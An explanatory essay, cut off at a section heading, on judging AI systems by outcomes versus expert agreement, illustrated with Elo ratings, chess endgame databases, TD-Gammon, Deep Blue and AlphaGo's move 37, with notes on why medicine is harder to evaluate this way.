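# Judging AI by results instead of expert opinion: chess and Go compared with medicine

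## Expert agreement, game results and the Elo rating

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have broadly two ways to tell whether a system does its job well. They can compare its answers with experts' answers to the same questions, or they can act on its answers and see what happens. For example, they can score a chess program by how often it picks the move a grandmaster would pick, or by how many games it wins.

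The choice between expert agreement and results matters most when the system may be better than the experts. Game results showed that chess and Go programs had become better, even when masters thought some of the programs' moves were mistakes. Medicine is harder to judge by results because the outcomes that matter to patients come slowly, vary by chance and depend on the treatment given. Doctors also cannot freely experiment to find out what a different decision would have done.

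A reference label is the answer a tester uses to mark a system's output right or wrong. If the labels come from experts, the system's expert agreement is the share of cases in which it gives the experts' answer. An outcome is what happened afterwards, such as a game won or a patient alive after 90 days. An engine is a program that plays or analyses a board game.

In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) sorted tests of AI behaviour into three groups: judgement by people or comparison with them, sets of benchmark problems, and matches between systems. Benchmark problems test results when the correct answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, as with logic puzzles, but they test agreement with experts when experts supplied the answers, as with X-rays labelled by radiologists.

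Scoring AI systems by their agreement with experts is still common, and for some purposes it is right. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared an AI judge's answers with a consensus of human experts. The judge sorted information sources into six types and decided whether each was state-controlled. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and reaches 1 when there are none, was 0.81 on source types and 0.97 on state control. Agreement with the experts was the right measure because the aim was to apply their editorial standards on a larger scale.

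### The ceiling on agreement

Agreement with experts is a poor measure when the aim is to do better than them. Suppose a test has 100 chess positions, each with exactly one best move, and the experts who supply the reference labels choose that move in 80 of them. A program that copies the experts, mistakes included, scores 100. A perfect player scores only 80, because the tester marks it wrong in the 20 positions where the experts missed the best move.

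Two more players make the problem clearer:

| Player | Best moves found | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | 100 | 80 |
| Player that corrects half of the experts' 20 mistakes | 90 | 90 |
| Copy of the experts | 80 | 100 |
| Player that repeats all 20 mistakes and adds 20 of its own | 60 | 80 |

The copy ranks first by agreement, and the perfect player ties with the worst of the four. An agreement of 80 is compatible with anything from 60 to 100 best moves. A system with an agreement of 100 plays exactly 80 best moves, the same as the experts. Each point of agreement above 80 lowers the maximum possible number of best moves by one. Training the perfect player to raise its agreement would therefore teach it the experts' mistakes.

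The weakest player in the table disagrees with the experts exactly as often as the perfect one, so disagreement is not a sign of skill. The tester needs the figures in the middle column, which nobody has in most fields. English draughts is a rare exception, because Jonathan Schaeffer solved the game, and Hernández-Orallo could describe the program Chinook as a proven optimal player. Real chess is also more complicated than the example, since many positions have several equally good moves. A perfect player would therefore sometimes disagree with the experts when neither had made a mistake.

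The experts in the example all agree, which real experts seldom do. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) measured how well experts and AI judges agreed on which claims an answer contained. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa between two experts averaged 0.48, while kappa between an expert and the better of the two AI judges was 0.59.

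The researchers described this result as alignment with a noisy panel rather than superiority to it, and they were right to be careful. A judge can agree with the experts more than they agree with each other because it is more accurate than they are. Suppose each expert answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and the experts' errors are independent. Two experts then agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for both right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for both wrong), while a judge that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time. But a judge can also reach higher agreement by picking up the panel's common leanings, including shared errors, without the quirks of any one member. The kappa figures alone are not enough to tell these two cases apart. The experts' own agreement also fell below the minimum that the researchers had set in advance as a condition for calling any judge adequate.

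### Marking by what happens

The same ceiling appears when a system is trained on experts' approval. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), two researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), use the word "prejudgement" for an expert's verdict on an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that a system that learns from such verdicts usually meets "an impenetrable ceiling" because it cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. They imagine a system trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical problems in terms of spirits. Getting past such explanations took experiments, and more agreement with the experts of the day would not have helped.

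They propose learning from signals that come from the environment, which can include reports from people. Someone who eats a cake and says it tasted good is reporting a consequence, while a pastry chef who approves of the recipe is judging the cake before tasting it. Likewise, a patient's report of pain counts as an outcome, but a specialist's opinion of the prescription does not.

Silver and Sutton are confident that such signals are plentiful, and for a health assistant they suggest resting heart rate and sleep duration, among others. Their confidence seems premature, because a signal can come from the world and still be the wrong one. A lower resting heart rate, for example, is only worth having if it goes with better health. Board games don't have this problem, because winning is the aim of the game and a count of wins measures it directly.

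### How the Elo rating works

Comparing players by counting wins is simple when two players meet repeatedly, but harder when thousands of players face different opponents, since seven wins against beginners mean less than seven against masters. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system that most of chess now uses to put such results on one scale.

The system starts from the expected score, a player's average result against a given opponent, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. An expected score of 0.75 can mean three wins and a loss in four games, or two wins and two draws. An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings, *d*, predicts the expected score:

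expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For two players with equal ratings, d = 0 and 10^0 = 1, so each has an expected score of 1/2. For a player 200 points ahead, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 0.76. For a player 400 points ahead, 10^(−1) = 0.1, and 1/1.1 gives 0.91. A player with a 400-point lead is therefore expected to score ten game points for every one the opponent scores, and each further 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten. The 400 in the formula only sets the size of a rating point.

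The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) uses a table instead of this formula. The table follows the slightly different curve that Elo first used, but gives the same 0.76 at 200 points and 0.92 at 400.

After a game, each player's rating moves in proportion to how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

K controls the speed of the correction. For adults, FIDE sets it at 40 for newcomers to the list, 20 for established players who have never reached 2400, and 10 for those who have. Suppose a player rated 2700 meets one rated 2500, both with K = 10. The favourite's expected score is 0.76. The favourite gains 10 × (1 − 0.76) = 2.4 points for a win, but loses 2.6 for a draw and 7.6 for a defeat. In each case, the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

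Over many games, these small corrections push a rating towards the value that predicts the player's results. For example, a player rated 2500 who scores 76% against others rated 2500 gains 2.6 points per game on average at first, because the formula predicts a score of only 50%. The gains shrink as the rating climbs and stop near 2700, where the formula predicts 76%.

The calculation scores each game only by its result, as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw or 0 for a loss. A win that began with a move every master watching took for a blunder counts as much as a textbook win, and a program that keeps beating masters will be rated above them whatever they think of its style. But a rating describes a player's results as a whole, so it can't be used to evaluate a single move, such as the celebrated move 37 that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016.

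Officials don't decide who wins a game, but they do choose how results are converted into rating points, and their choices can matter. FIDE used to count any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so even the strongest grandmaster never had an expected score above 92%. In October 2025 it dropped this rule for players rated 2650 or more, to stop them collecting points from amateurs. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports a calculation of the effect by the chess statistician Jeff Sonas. A top grandmaster who plays 13 games against very weak opponents will typically score about 12.5. Under the old rule the expected total was 12, so the grandmaster gained 5 rating points. Under the new rule the expected total is 13, so the grandmaster loses 5.

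Sonas's figures also show that later games can contradict the forecasts based on ratings. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000, or 96.5%. FIDE's table gives at least 98% for gaps that wide, so it somewhat overestimated the favourites' results. When expert labels are the reference, having the same experts label more cases could never expose an error in those labels in this way.

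Elo ratings are relative to the opponents, which Hernández-Orallo considers the main problem with all testing by matches. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. Ratings from two groups of players who never meet therefore have no common zero. Regan (2023), in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, listed the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544, at a time when Magnus Carlsen was the only human above 2800. The formula can't reliably predict a match between them from these ratings unless games connect the engines' list with the human one.

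Opponents can also be too weak to reveal a player's strength. A player who wins every game has a score of 1, but no finite rating difference gives an expected score of 1, so FIDE enters a notional 800 points in its table. The player is clearly better than these opponents, but nobody can tell by how much until the player faces someone who occasionally draws.

### What makes a result clean

Game results carry this much weight because chess and Go meet five conditions.

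The rules of chess determine the result of a game, so both players, their supporters and the arbiter agree on a checkmate without assessing how well either side played.

A chess game produces a result within hours. FIDE requires at least two hours per side for 60 moves in games between strong players, but even these games usually end the same day. Two engines can finish a game much faster.

Testers can restart a game from the same position as often as they want. This works best with engines, because a tester can restore a program to its earlier state, while a human opponent gets tired and learns from the last game.

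Organisers must register a tournament with FIDE before it begins, normally three days ahead, or 30 days ahead if a player rated above 2700 takes part. Once both players have made a move, the game counts towards their ratings, with narrow exceptions for fair-play cases and events beyond anyone's control. Players therefore cannot raise their ratings by reporting only their good results.

And a losing experiment harms nobody. A programmer can let an engine try an absurd opening ten thousand times and lose nothing except electricity.

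Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives a similar list in answer to a different question, which tasks AI learns most easily. These are tasks with an agreed truth, where a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check has little noise and solutions can be ranked. A single game is a noisy check because the better player sometimes loses. Averaging over many games reduces the noise and turns wins and losses into a graded score. Wei's list leaves out harm and complete records, which hardly matter for a sudoku. They do matter for a new diet, one of Wei's own examples of a claim that is hard to check, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population.

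Computer-checked mathematical proof meets most of the five conditions. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that within a day of the release of a proof in November 2026, dozens of people had recompiled it and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Experts only had to check that the formal statement of the theorem was correct. Medicine lacks quick results, fresh starts from the same position and harmless failures, and it only sometimes has clear-cut outcomes and complete records.

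The most serious problem for medicine is that a case cannot be restarted, so nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened with a different treatment. An engine tester can compare two moves by playing on from the same position many times with each, but a doctor cannot return a patient to the morning of admission and try the other drug. Comparing different patients who received different drugs can cause confounding, a distortion in which the reason for choosing a treatment also affects the outcome, as when doctors reserve a drug for the sickest patients. The usual protection is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, so that the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment.

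## Before 2016: chess and backgammon programs correct the experts

Computers were overturning expert opinion about board games more than thirty years before AlphaGo. In the 1980s Ken Thompson calculated the true result of every position in some chess endings. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program changed the way masters open the game, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Thompson's calculations proved his results, while the evidence about backgammon openings came from thousands of repeated games and the evidence for Deep Blue came from a six-game match.

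### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame database lists every possible arrangement of a few chess pieces, with the result of each under perfect play. A program that looks forward from a position soon faces too many continuations to follow, so the builders of these databases start at the end of the game and work backwards. For an ending that White is trying to win, the program goes through these steps:

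1. It lists every legal placement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Five pieces on 64 squares give at most 2 × 64^5 positions, or about 2.1 billion.
2. It marks every checkmate of the black king as a loss for Black.
3. It marks a position with White to move as a win if at least one move leads to a marked loss for Black.
4. It marks a position with Black to move as a loss if every legal move leads to a marked win for White.
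5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a round adds no new marks. White cannot force a win from any position that is still unmarked.

Suppose Black has two legal moves, and one of them allows checkmate on the next move. The program leaves the position unmarked at first, because the other move may be safe. If it finds in a later round that the other move also leads to a win for White, it marks the original position as a loss for Black. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program has to solve the smaller endings first.

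The result is a proof because step 4 counts a position as a loss for Black only if every Black reply fails, including replies that no master has ever considered. The calculation uses only the rules of chess, not anyone's opinion of what makes a good move. The number of rounds also gives the length of the win.

### Two bishops against a knight

Thompson, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, applied this method to the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a defensive position near the corner of the board. They judged that the bishops "win in most cases" but could not win if the defender reached this position. *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in the chess endings magazine *EG*, reports that every authority since 1851 had agreed. Jonathan Speelman was a little more cautious in 1981, listing the position as unresolved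 but "probably a draw", according to NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a note on a code change to the chess engine Stockfish.

The magazine's editor, John Roycroft, had already cast doubt on the old verdict in 1972 by showing that the bishops could drive the defender out of the corner. But he could not tell whether the defender could then set up the same position in another corner. When Thompson wrote to ask which five-piece ending to compute, Roycroft recommended this one.

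Thompson's chess machine, Belle, showed that the bishops win from the Kling and Horwitz position and from almost every other position, apart from some short draws. The longest wins take 66 moves before White captures the knight, further than anyone had been able to calculate by hand. In these wins, the defender reaches the Kling and Horwitz position in one corner and the bishops force the defender out. About 23 moves follow that, according to EG, appear in no book and are marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery". During these moves the defender repeatedly tries and fails to rebuild the position in another corner.

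Roycroft warned readers against trusting computers blindly in unfamiliar territory, though he found this demonstration convincing. His caution was reasonable, since a bug could produce a false proof. The best protection is for someone else to repeat the calculation with different code. Bourzutschky, Tamplin and Haworth did this in *Chess endgames* for six-piece endings without pawns, and compared their results with earlier ones by Thompson and by the computer scientist Lewis Stiller. They found discrepancies in only three endings, each of a single move.

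Experts also misjudged the endgame of queen against two bishops. Stiller traces the belief that it is generally a draw back to Salvio in 1634. Giovanni Lolli agreed in 1763, and this view remained largely unchanged until Thompson's computation found a win that takes 71 moves.

### What happened to the fifty-move rule

These discoveries conflicted with a tournament chess rule that lets a player claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Hashemi (2023), in *The Saving 75-move rule*, traces the limit to a 1561 book by Ruy López. The rule is meant to stop someone from playing on forever in a position that cannot be won, and players once believed that 50 moves were enough for any winnable ending. Analysts found exceptions early in the twentieth century, and FIDE allowed extra moves for some of them.

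Roycroft's article also listed two bishops against a knight as an ending that needed a longer limit. In the late 1980s FIDE allowed 75 moves in six endings, including this one and queen against two bishops. That was long enough for the wins of 66 and 71 moves that Thompson had found in these two endings. But computers kept finding longer wins. In 1991 Stiller reported that rook and bishop against two knights could take 223 moves. Haworth writes in *Strategies for Constrained Optimisation* that FIDE then "gave up the chase" and restored the 50-move limit for all endings in 1992. Hashemi is less sure of the date but says the uniform limit was in place by 2001. Since 2014 a game has also ended automatically after 75 moves without a capture or pawn move, even if neither player claims a draw.

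FIDE did not dispute the proofs. Its reasons for a uniform limit were that defenders get tired and organisers have to keep tournaments on schedule. Haworth argues that neither reason applies to games played with computer assistance, and that the limit denies players complex wins they could achieve.

The 50-move rule also changes the correct answer for some positions, so an endgame database proves results only under the rules its builders assumed. According to Haworth's figures, about 11% of the winning positions with two bishops against a knight need more than 50 moves, so in a tournament the defender can claim a draw in them. White needs only 45 moves from the Kling and Horwitz position, so the old verdict on it was wrong with or without the limit, provided the count starts there. In their six-piece calculations, Bourzutschky and colleagues found that the rule affected 63 of 135 endings.

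### TD-Gammon learns from the result

Backgammon has far too many positions for a complete database. Two players each race 15 checkers around a board by rolling two dice, and landing on a lone opposing checker sends it back to the start. A win normally scores one point, or two if the loser has not taken any checkers off the board, which is called a gammon.

Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, first built Neurogammon, a program trained to copy moves chosen by experts. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. In the early 1990s he built TD-Gammon, which learned from the results of games it played against itself (self-play) instead of from expert moves.

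TD-Gammon used a neural network to estimate each side's chances of winning a single game or a gammon from a given position. At the start of training, these estimates were random. After each roll of the dice, the program estimated the position that each legal move would produce and played the move with the best estimate. It then used the next position to correct its estimate of the previous one.

Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and one turn later gives White 50%. The training procedure treats the later figure as slightly better informed, because the game is closer to its end. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves the earlier estimate a tenth of the way towards the later one:

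0.60 + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.59

The procedure changes the network's weights to produce roughly this shift, which also changes the estimates for similar positions. It makes smaller corrections to the estimates for earlier positions in the game. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the later estimate. Information about who won therefore spreads over many games, first to positions near the end and then to earlier ones. The "TD" stands for temporal difference, the gap between two successive estimates.

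The first version received only a plain description of the board and became about as good as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added features of the position that backgammon experts consider important, and the program improved further. The later versions thus used expert knowledge to describe the board, but the results of games were still the test of whether an estimate was right.

In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro gave the results against leading players:

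| Version | Training games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Several masters | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Several masters | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |

The average loss fell from 0.25 points per game to 0.18 and then to 0.03. These figures are weak evidence of steady progress to the level of a world champion, because the dice make such short matches very noisy. Players can also double the stakes during a game, so one game may be worth four points or more. If results vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over 40 games has a standard error (the typical error due to luck) of 3/√40, or about 0.47 points. Robertie's winning margin of 0.03 is far smaller, so the match is consistent with either player being clearly better.

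### Rollouts and the opening moves

The stronger evidence about TD-Gammon's judgement came from particular moves. With an opening roll of 4-1, most experts had for decades used the 1 to move a lone checker to their own five-point, a valuable position. The opponent might hit it, but they hoped to cover it with a second checker on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate its two rearmost checkers. By 1995 most tournament players had switched to TD-Gammon's move.

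Backgammon players could test the disagreement with rollouts. A rollout estimates what a position is worth by playing the game on from it many times. Players had long done this by hand, but a good program could play far more games. To compare two opening moves, an analyst makes each one on the board, has the program play thousands of games from each resulting position, and compares the average number of points won.

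Suppose 100 rollouts after move A, without doubling, give these results:

| Result | Points | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Gammon won | +2 | 13 |
| Single game won | +1 | 40 |
| Single game lost | −1 | 35 |
| Gammon lost | −2 | 12 |

The total is 26 + 40 − 35 − 24 = 7 points, so the average is 0.07 points per game. To find the standard deviation, take the average of the squared scores, which is (13 × 4 + 40 × 1 + 35 × 1 + 12 × 4)/100 = 1.75. Subtracting the square of the average leaves about 1.745, and the square root is 1.32. The standard error is then

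1.32 / √100 = 0.13

An estimate usually lies within two standard errors of the value that endless rollouts would give. Move A is therefore probably worth between about −0.19 and 0.33 points, so 100 games are too few to tell whether it does better than break even.

Suppose move B averages 0.03 points over 100 games, with the same spread. Move A is ahead by 0.04, but both averages contain luck, so the standard error of the difference is larger: √(0.13² + 0.13²), or about 0.18. Playing 100 times as many games, 10,000 for each move, only divides the error by ten, to about 0.018. If the gap is still 0.04, it is just over two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that A is better. At ten minutes a game, two people would need more than 3,000 hours to play the 20,000 games.

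Statistics from ordinary games are a poor substitute for rollouts. In a database of games by top chess players, cited in Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), White won 33% and drew 42% of more than a million games that began with the usual pawn move 1.e4. After the rare 1.a3, White won 29% and drew about 40% of 574 games. White's average scores were 0.54 and 0.49. Klein is wary of the second figure because the sample is small, but its standard error is only about 0.016, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Confounding is a greater worry, because players who choose 1.a3 may be weaker than their opponents or may save it for games they don't take seriously. A rollout removes these differences because the same program plays both sides after either move.

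But a program can play badly, and more rollouts don't correct that. Klein describes a chess endgame in which rollouts with random moves can mislead. After one move by White, nearly every black reply loses, but a single reply saves the draw. After a different move, White can force a win but could spoil it by accident. Random rollouts can therefore favor the first move, even though the second is better.

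Suppose Black has 20 replies to White's first candidate move, of which 19 lose and one draws. Random replies give White an average score of 0.975, but a competent opponent would always find the draw and hold White to 0.5. Suppose the second candidate wins with correct play, but White spoils the win in 10% of random games, each of which ends in a draw, so its average is 0.95. The rollouts therefore rank the wrong move first, and running a million more would reduce the standard error without correcting the ranking.

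TD-Gammon's rollouts were much more trustworthy than rollouts with random moves because it played much better. They still depended on how well it played the positions that followed each opening. If it had been unusually bad at playing with a lone checker on the five-point, its rollouts would have undervalued the experts' old move. This became less of a concern as other programs produced similar results for the 4-1 roll. For a 2-1 roll, the old and new moves scored almost equally in later rollouts, so the experts had not been wrong about every opening roll.

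In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) places TD-Gammon and Deep Blue among the advances that came from experiments and engineering, with many theoretical questions still open. Nobody had proved that TD-Gammon's training would lead to good play, or that its opening moves were best. Players changed their minds because the moves kept doing well.

### Deep Blue and the moves that frightened Kasparov

Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by searching ahead. Its special chips examined enormous numbers of continuations and scored the position at the end of each with a formula that its developers had tuned. Kasparov beat it 4–2 in 1996. IBM then hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve the chess knowledge in the formula, and in May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match under tournament conditions.

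Kasparov won the first game, but one of Deep Blue's last moves puzzled him. On move 44, in a losing position, Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 for no obvious reason. Kasparov's team compared this with a more natural rook move to f5. They concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated a forced checkmate 20 or more moves ahead and played the move to d1 to avoid it.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's developers, later said the move came from a bug, an explanation Klein repeats. IBM never made the source code public, so this rests on the developers' word. It is easy to believe, though, because Hsu also described crashes during games and a bug that made a queen appear in a corner of the board.

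The second game caused a much bigger dispute. Deep Blue could have won material by moving its queen to b6, and most chess programs of the time would have done so. Instead it exchanged pawns on move 36 and placed a bishop on e4 on move 37, which left Kasparov, playing Black, with no counterplay. Kasparov did not believe a computer would give up an immediate gain for a better position, and suggested that a person had intervened. After the match he wrote in *Time* that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

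Engines have since supported Deep Blue's choice. Kasparov later noted that modern engines find the bishop move within seconds, and wrote that he had been wrong and owed the Deep Blue team an apology. Klein also tried Rebel 8.0, a commercial program from 1996, on a modern computer. At first it rated the queen move clearly best and did not include the bishop move in its top four. After several hours it ranked the bishop move first.

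Klein concludes that programs of the period could find the move. The software could, but it ran for hours on a modern machine, which allowed far more calculation than a home computer could have done during a game in 1997. Deep Blue's chips also searched vastly faster than a home computer, so the experiment still removes the main reason for suspecting human help, although no later analysis can show what happened in IBM's room that day.

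Kasparov had trained against Fritz, a program known for grabbing pawns, and Klein suggests that this misled him about what a computer could do. If Hsu is right about the bug, Kasparov's camp mistook a programming error for deep calculation in the first game, and Kasparov attributed the computer's calculation to a human in the second.

Deep Blue had not played the second game perfectly either. It made a poor king move on move 44, and Kasparov resigned a move later. The next morning his friends told him that he could have forced a draw by repeatedly checking the white king. The arbiter had recorded a win for Deep Blue because a player who resigns loses, whatever the position. The official result therefore depended on Kasparov's mistaken opinion that he was lost.

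### Proof, repeated play and a six-game match

Thompson's calculation can settle an argument about a single move for good. If one move keeps a forced win and another allows a draw, the first is better, and no further games are needed to prove it. But most disputed moves in chess, including Deep Blue's bishop move, come from positions with far too many pieces for this method.

Rollouts work in any position that a program can play, but they produce an average with a margin of error, and the comparison is biased if the program misplays one option more than the other. A better program can therefore change a conclusion based on rollouts, while a correct endgame database stays correct unless the rules change.

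The Deep Blue match tested two players over six whole games. Deep Blue scored 3.5 points, an average of 0.58 per game, with a standard error of about 0.15 based on the spread of its results. Two equal players would each expect to average 0.5, which is only about half a standard error lower. This calculation is rough with so few games, but it shows that the match was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. If Kasparov had found the draw in the second game and nothing else had changed, the match would have ended 3–3. Later analysis also found that he had missed a win in the fifth game, which ended in a draw.

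The match showed that Deep Blue could compete with the world champion, which many people had doubted. Showing that it was better would have taken about 80 games with the same average score and the same spread of results. Kasparov demanded another rematch, but IBM never played one.

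## 2016: AlphaGo's move 37 and what one game can show

For eighteen years after Deep Blue's victory, no Go program could beat a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, did so in October 2015, beating the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game surprised nearly every expert watching and has since become the standard example of a machine finding something experts had missed. But the match lasted only five games, and the position before move 37 came up only once.

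Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures opposing stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White gets extra points to compensate (7.5 in the Seoul match). A player has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, so nobody can search every continuation. It is also hard to tell who is ahead in a half-finished game, and programmers had never found a formula for scoring Go positions that worked as well as Deep Blue's did for chess.

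### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo was first trained to imitate human players. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being played, on 30 million positions from human games on an internet server. In positions outside the training set, the network's first choice matched the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with a previous best of 44.4%. A program that plays far worse than experts can improve a lot by copying them. Agreement with experts was a useful measure at this stage because small increases in it made AlphaGo much stronger.

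The researchers then stopped scoring the network by how well it matched human moves. They had a copy of it play against its own earlier versions, and counted each game as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a win, the training procedure made all the moves the network had played slightly more likely in similar positions, and after a loss, slightly less likely. This rewarded some bad moves in games the network won and penalized some good moves in games it lost, but over many games, good moves turn up more often on the winning side. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people.

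The third component was a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The researchers first trained it on complete human games, using the result of each game as the label for every position in it. Successive positions differ by one stone and share one result, so they contain far less information about winning than the same number of positions from different games. The network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the errors on training and new positions were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

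During play, AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search, which repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves that the search has already explored. At each turn, take the move with the highest total of its average result so far and a bonus.
2. On reaching a new position, use the policy network to give each legal move a probability.
3. Estimate who will win from there by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick rollout.
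4. Add this estimate to the running average of every move on the path.

When time is up, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

The bonus is how the policy network influences the search. It is larger for moves that the network considers likely, and it shrinks as the search tries them:

bonus = c × P × √(all simulations) / (1 + simulations of this move)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move and c is a constant. Suppose c is 5, and results run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search has run 10,000 simulations, 9,000 of which began with a natural move A. The rest began with moves that turned out clearly worse. Move A has P = 0.5 and an average result of 0.02. Its bonus is 5 × 0.5 × 100 / 9,001, or about 0.028, so its total is 0.048. Move B has P = 0.0001, and the search has never tried it. If untried moves start with an average of 0, B's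 total is just its bonus, 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05. This is slightly more than A's total, so the search now tries B.

Suppose B's results average 0.10. After one simulation, B's bonus halves to 0.025 but its total rises to 0.125, so the search tries it again. The search keeps returning to B as long as the results stay that good, and after about 9,000 more simulations it has tried B more often than A. The program then plays B, a move to which its policy network assigned a probability of one in 10,000. If B's first results had been poor, the search would have gone back to A.

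The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger one that had been trained to win. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players spread their choices over several promising moves, while training to win concentrates on a single move. AlphaGo therefore still used expert opinion when it played Lee, but as a guide to which moves to examine first. Evaluations from the value network and the rollouts could then lead it to choose a different move.

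### The shoulder hit

AlphaGo played Black in game 2. Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo replied with a stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. They normally use it against a stone on the third line, to stop the opponent from expanding towards the centre.

A shoulder hit has a drawback, because the opponent can extend along the edge and secure the points underneath. White stones on the third line enclose two rows of points and stones on the fourth line enclose three, so a shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone offers White 50% more territory than one against a third-line stone. In return, Black gets influence in the centre, which may or may not turn into points later, and Go teachers considered this a bad trade.

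Michael Redmond, an American professional ranked 9 dan, the top rank, was commentating in English and thought the move was a transmission error. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, writing in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* before the third game, reported that Redmond proposed a "more normal move" lower down to support Black's stones in the corner. Regan himself at first thought move 37 looked like a beginner's move that would let White firm up the whole right side. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread that emeraldemon started during the game, one player passed on a rumour that Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan professional, and some colleagues had laughed at a move by AlphaGo, and wondered if it was this one. Another player was less shocked, and pointed out that the Japanese professional Takemiya had played even higher moves, on the sixth line, against an opponent's territory.

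Fan Hui also found the move odd at first. After about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the stones AlphaGo already had on the board, and he called it beautiful and "not a human move". He had played the program for months and knew it better than the other experts, but he was also advising DeepMind. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) made a similar point on the day of the game, linking move 37 to AlphaGo's earlier play. AlphaGo had broken with normal practice at moves 13 and 15 by playing elsewhere before extending along the bottom, and move 37 helped make those choices work. AlphaGo, playing Black, ended up with 10 points of territory in that area.

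Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply. He defended towards the top of the board instead of taking the territory on offer, a response that the professional An Younggil called "exquisite". The game went on for another 173 moves before Lee resigned.

The experts disagreed about when Lee had lost the game. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal the next day that Lee had a good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. An thought the lead had changed hands several times. Lee said he had never felt ahead and that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said AlphaGo's estimates had pointed to a win from about halfway. At that point, according to another American Go E-Journal report, the professional commentators couldn't tell who was leading.

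AlphaGo's play was harder to read because it chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Commentators thought its move 167 was a plain mistake that gave Lee new hope. Afterwards, An suggested that a slack-looking move from AlphaGo might be better understood as a declaration of victory.

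### One in 10,000

After the match, Google announced that the chance of a human playing move 37 had been 1 in 10,000. The figure is a prediction of human play, not of the move's chance of success. According to Redmond, a DeepMind programmer found the figure in AlphaGo's files. The move had been "on the edge" of the search, and the analysis of variations then moved it to first place, much like move B in the example above.

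A low probability does not show that a move is good. With 250 legal moves, the average probability is 1 in 250, so the 1 in 10,000 that the network assigned to move 37 was one-fortieth of the average. Most moves that people almost never play are terrible, such as filling in one's own territory. Moves this improbable are also played more often than once in 10,000 turns, because a position can contain many of them. If every position had 100 moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, people would play one of them on 1% of their turns, or about ten times in the 1,033 moves of the five games in Seoul.

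The forecast also depends on whose games the network learned from. A network trained on human games gave the move almost no chance. KataGo, an open-source Go engine, learned mainly from self-play, as AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero did. KataGo's main developer reports, in a comment on *What was so great about Move 37*, that a recent version of its policy network gives the move a probability of about 25%, which makes it one of the obvious candidates before any search.

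### Lee's move 78

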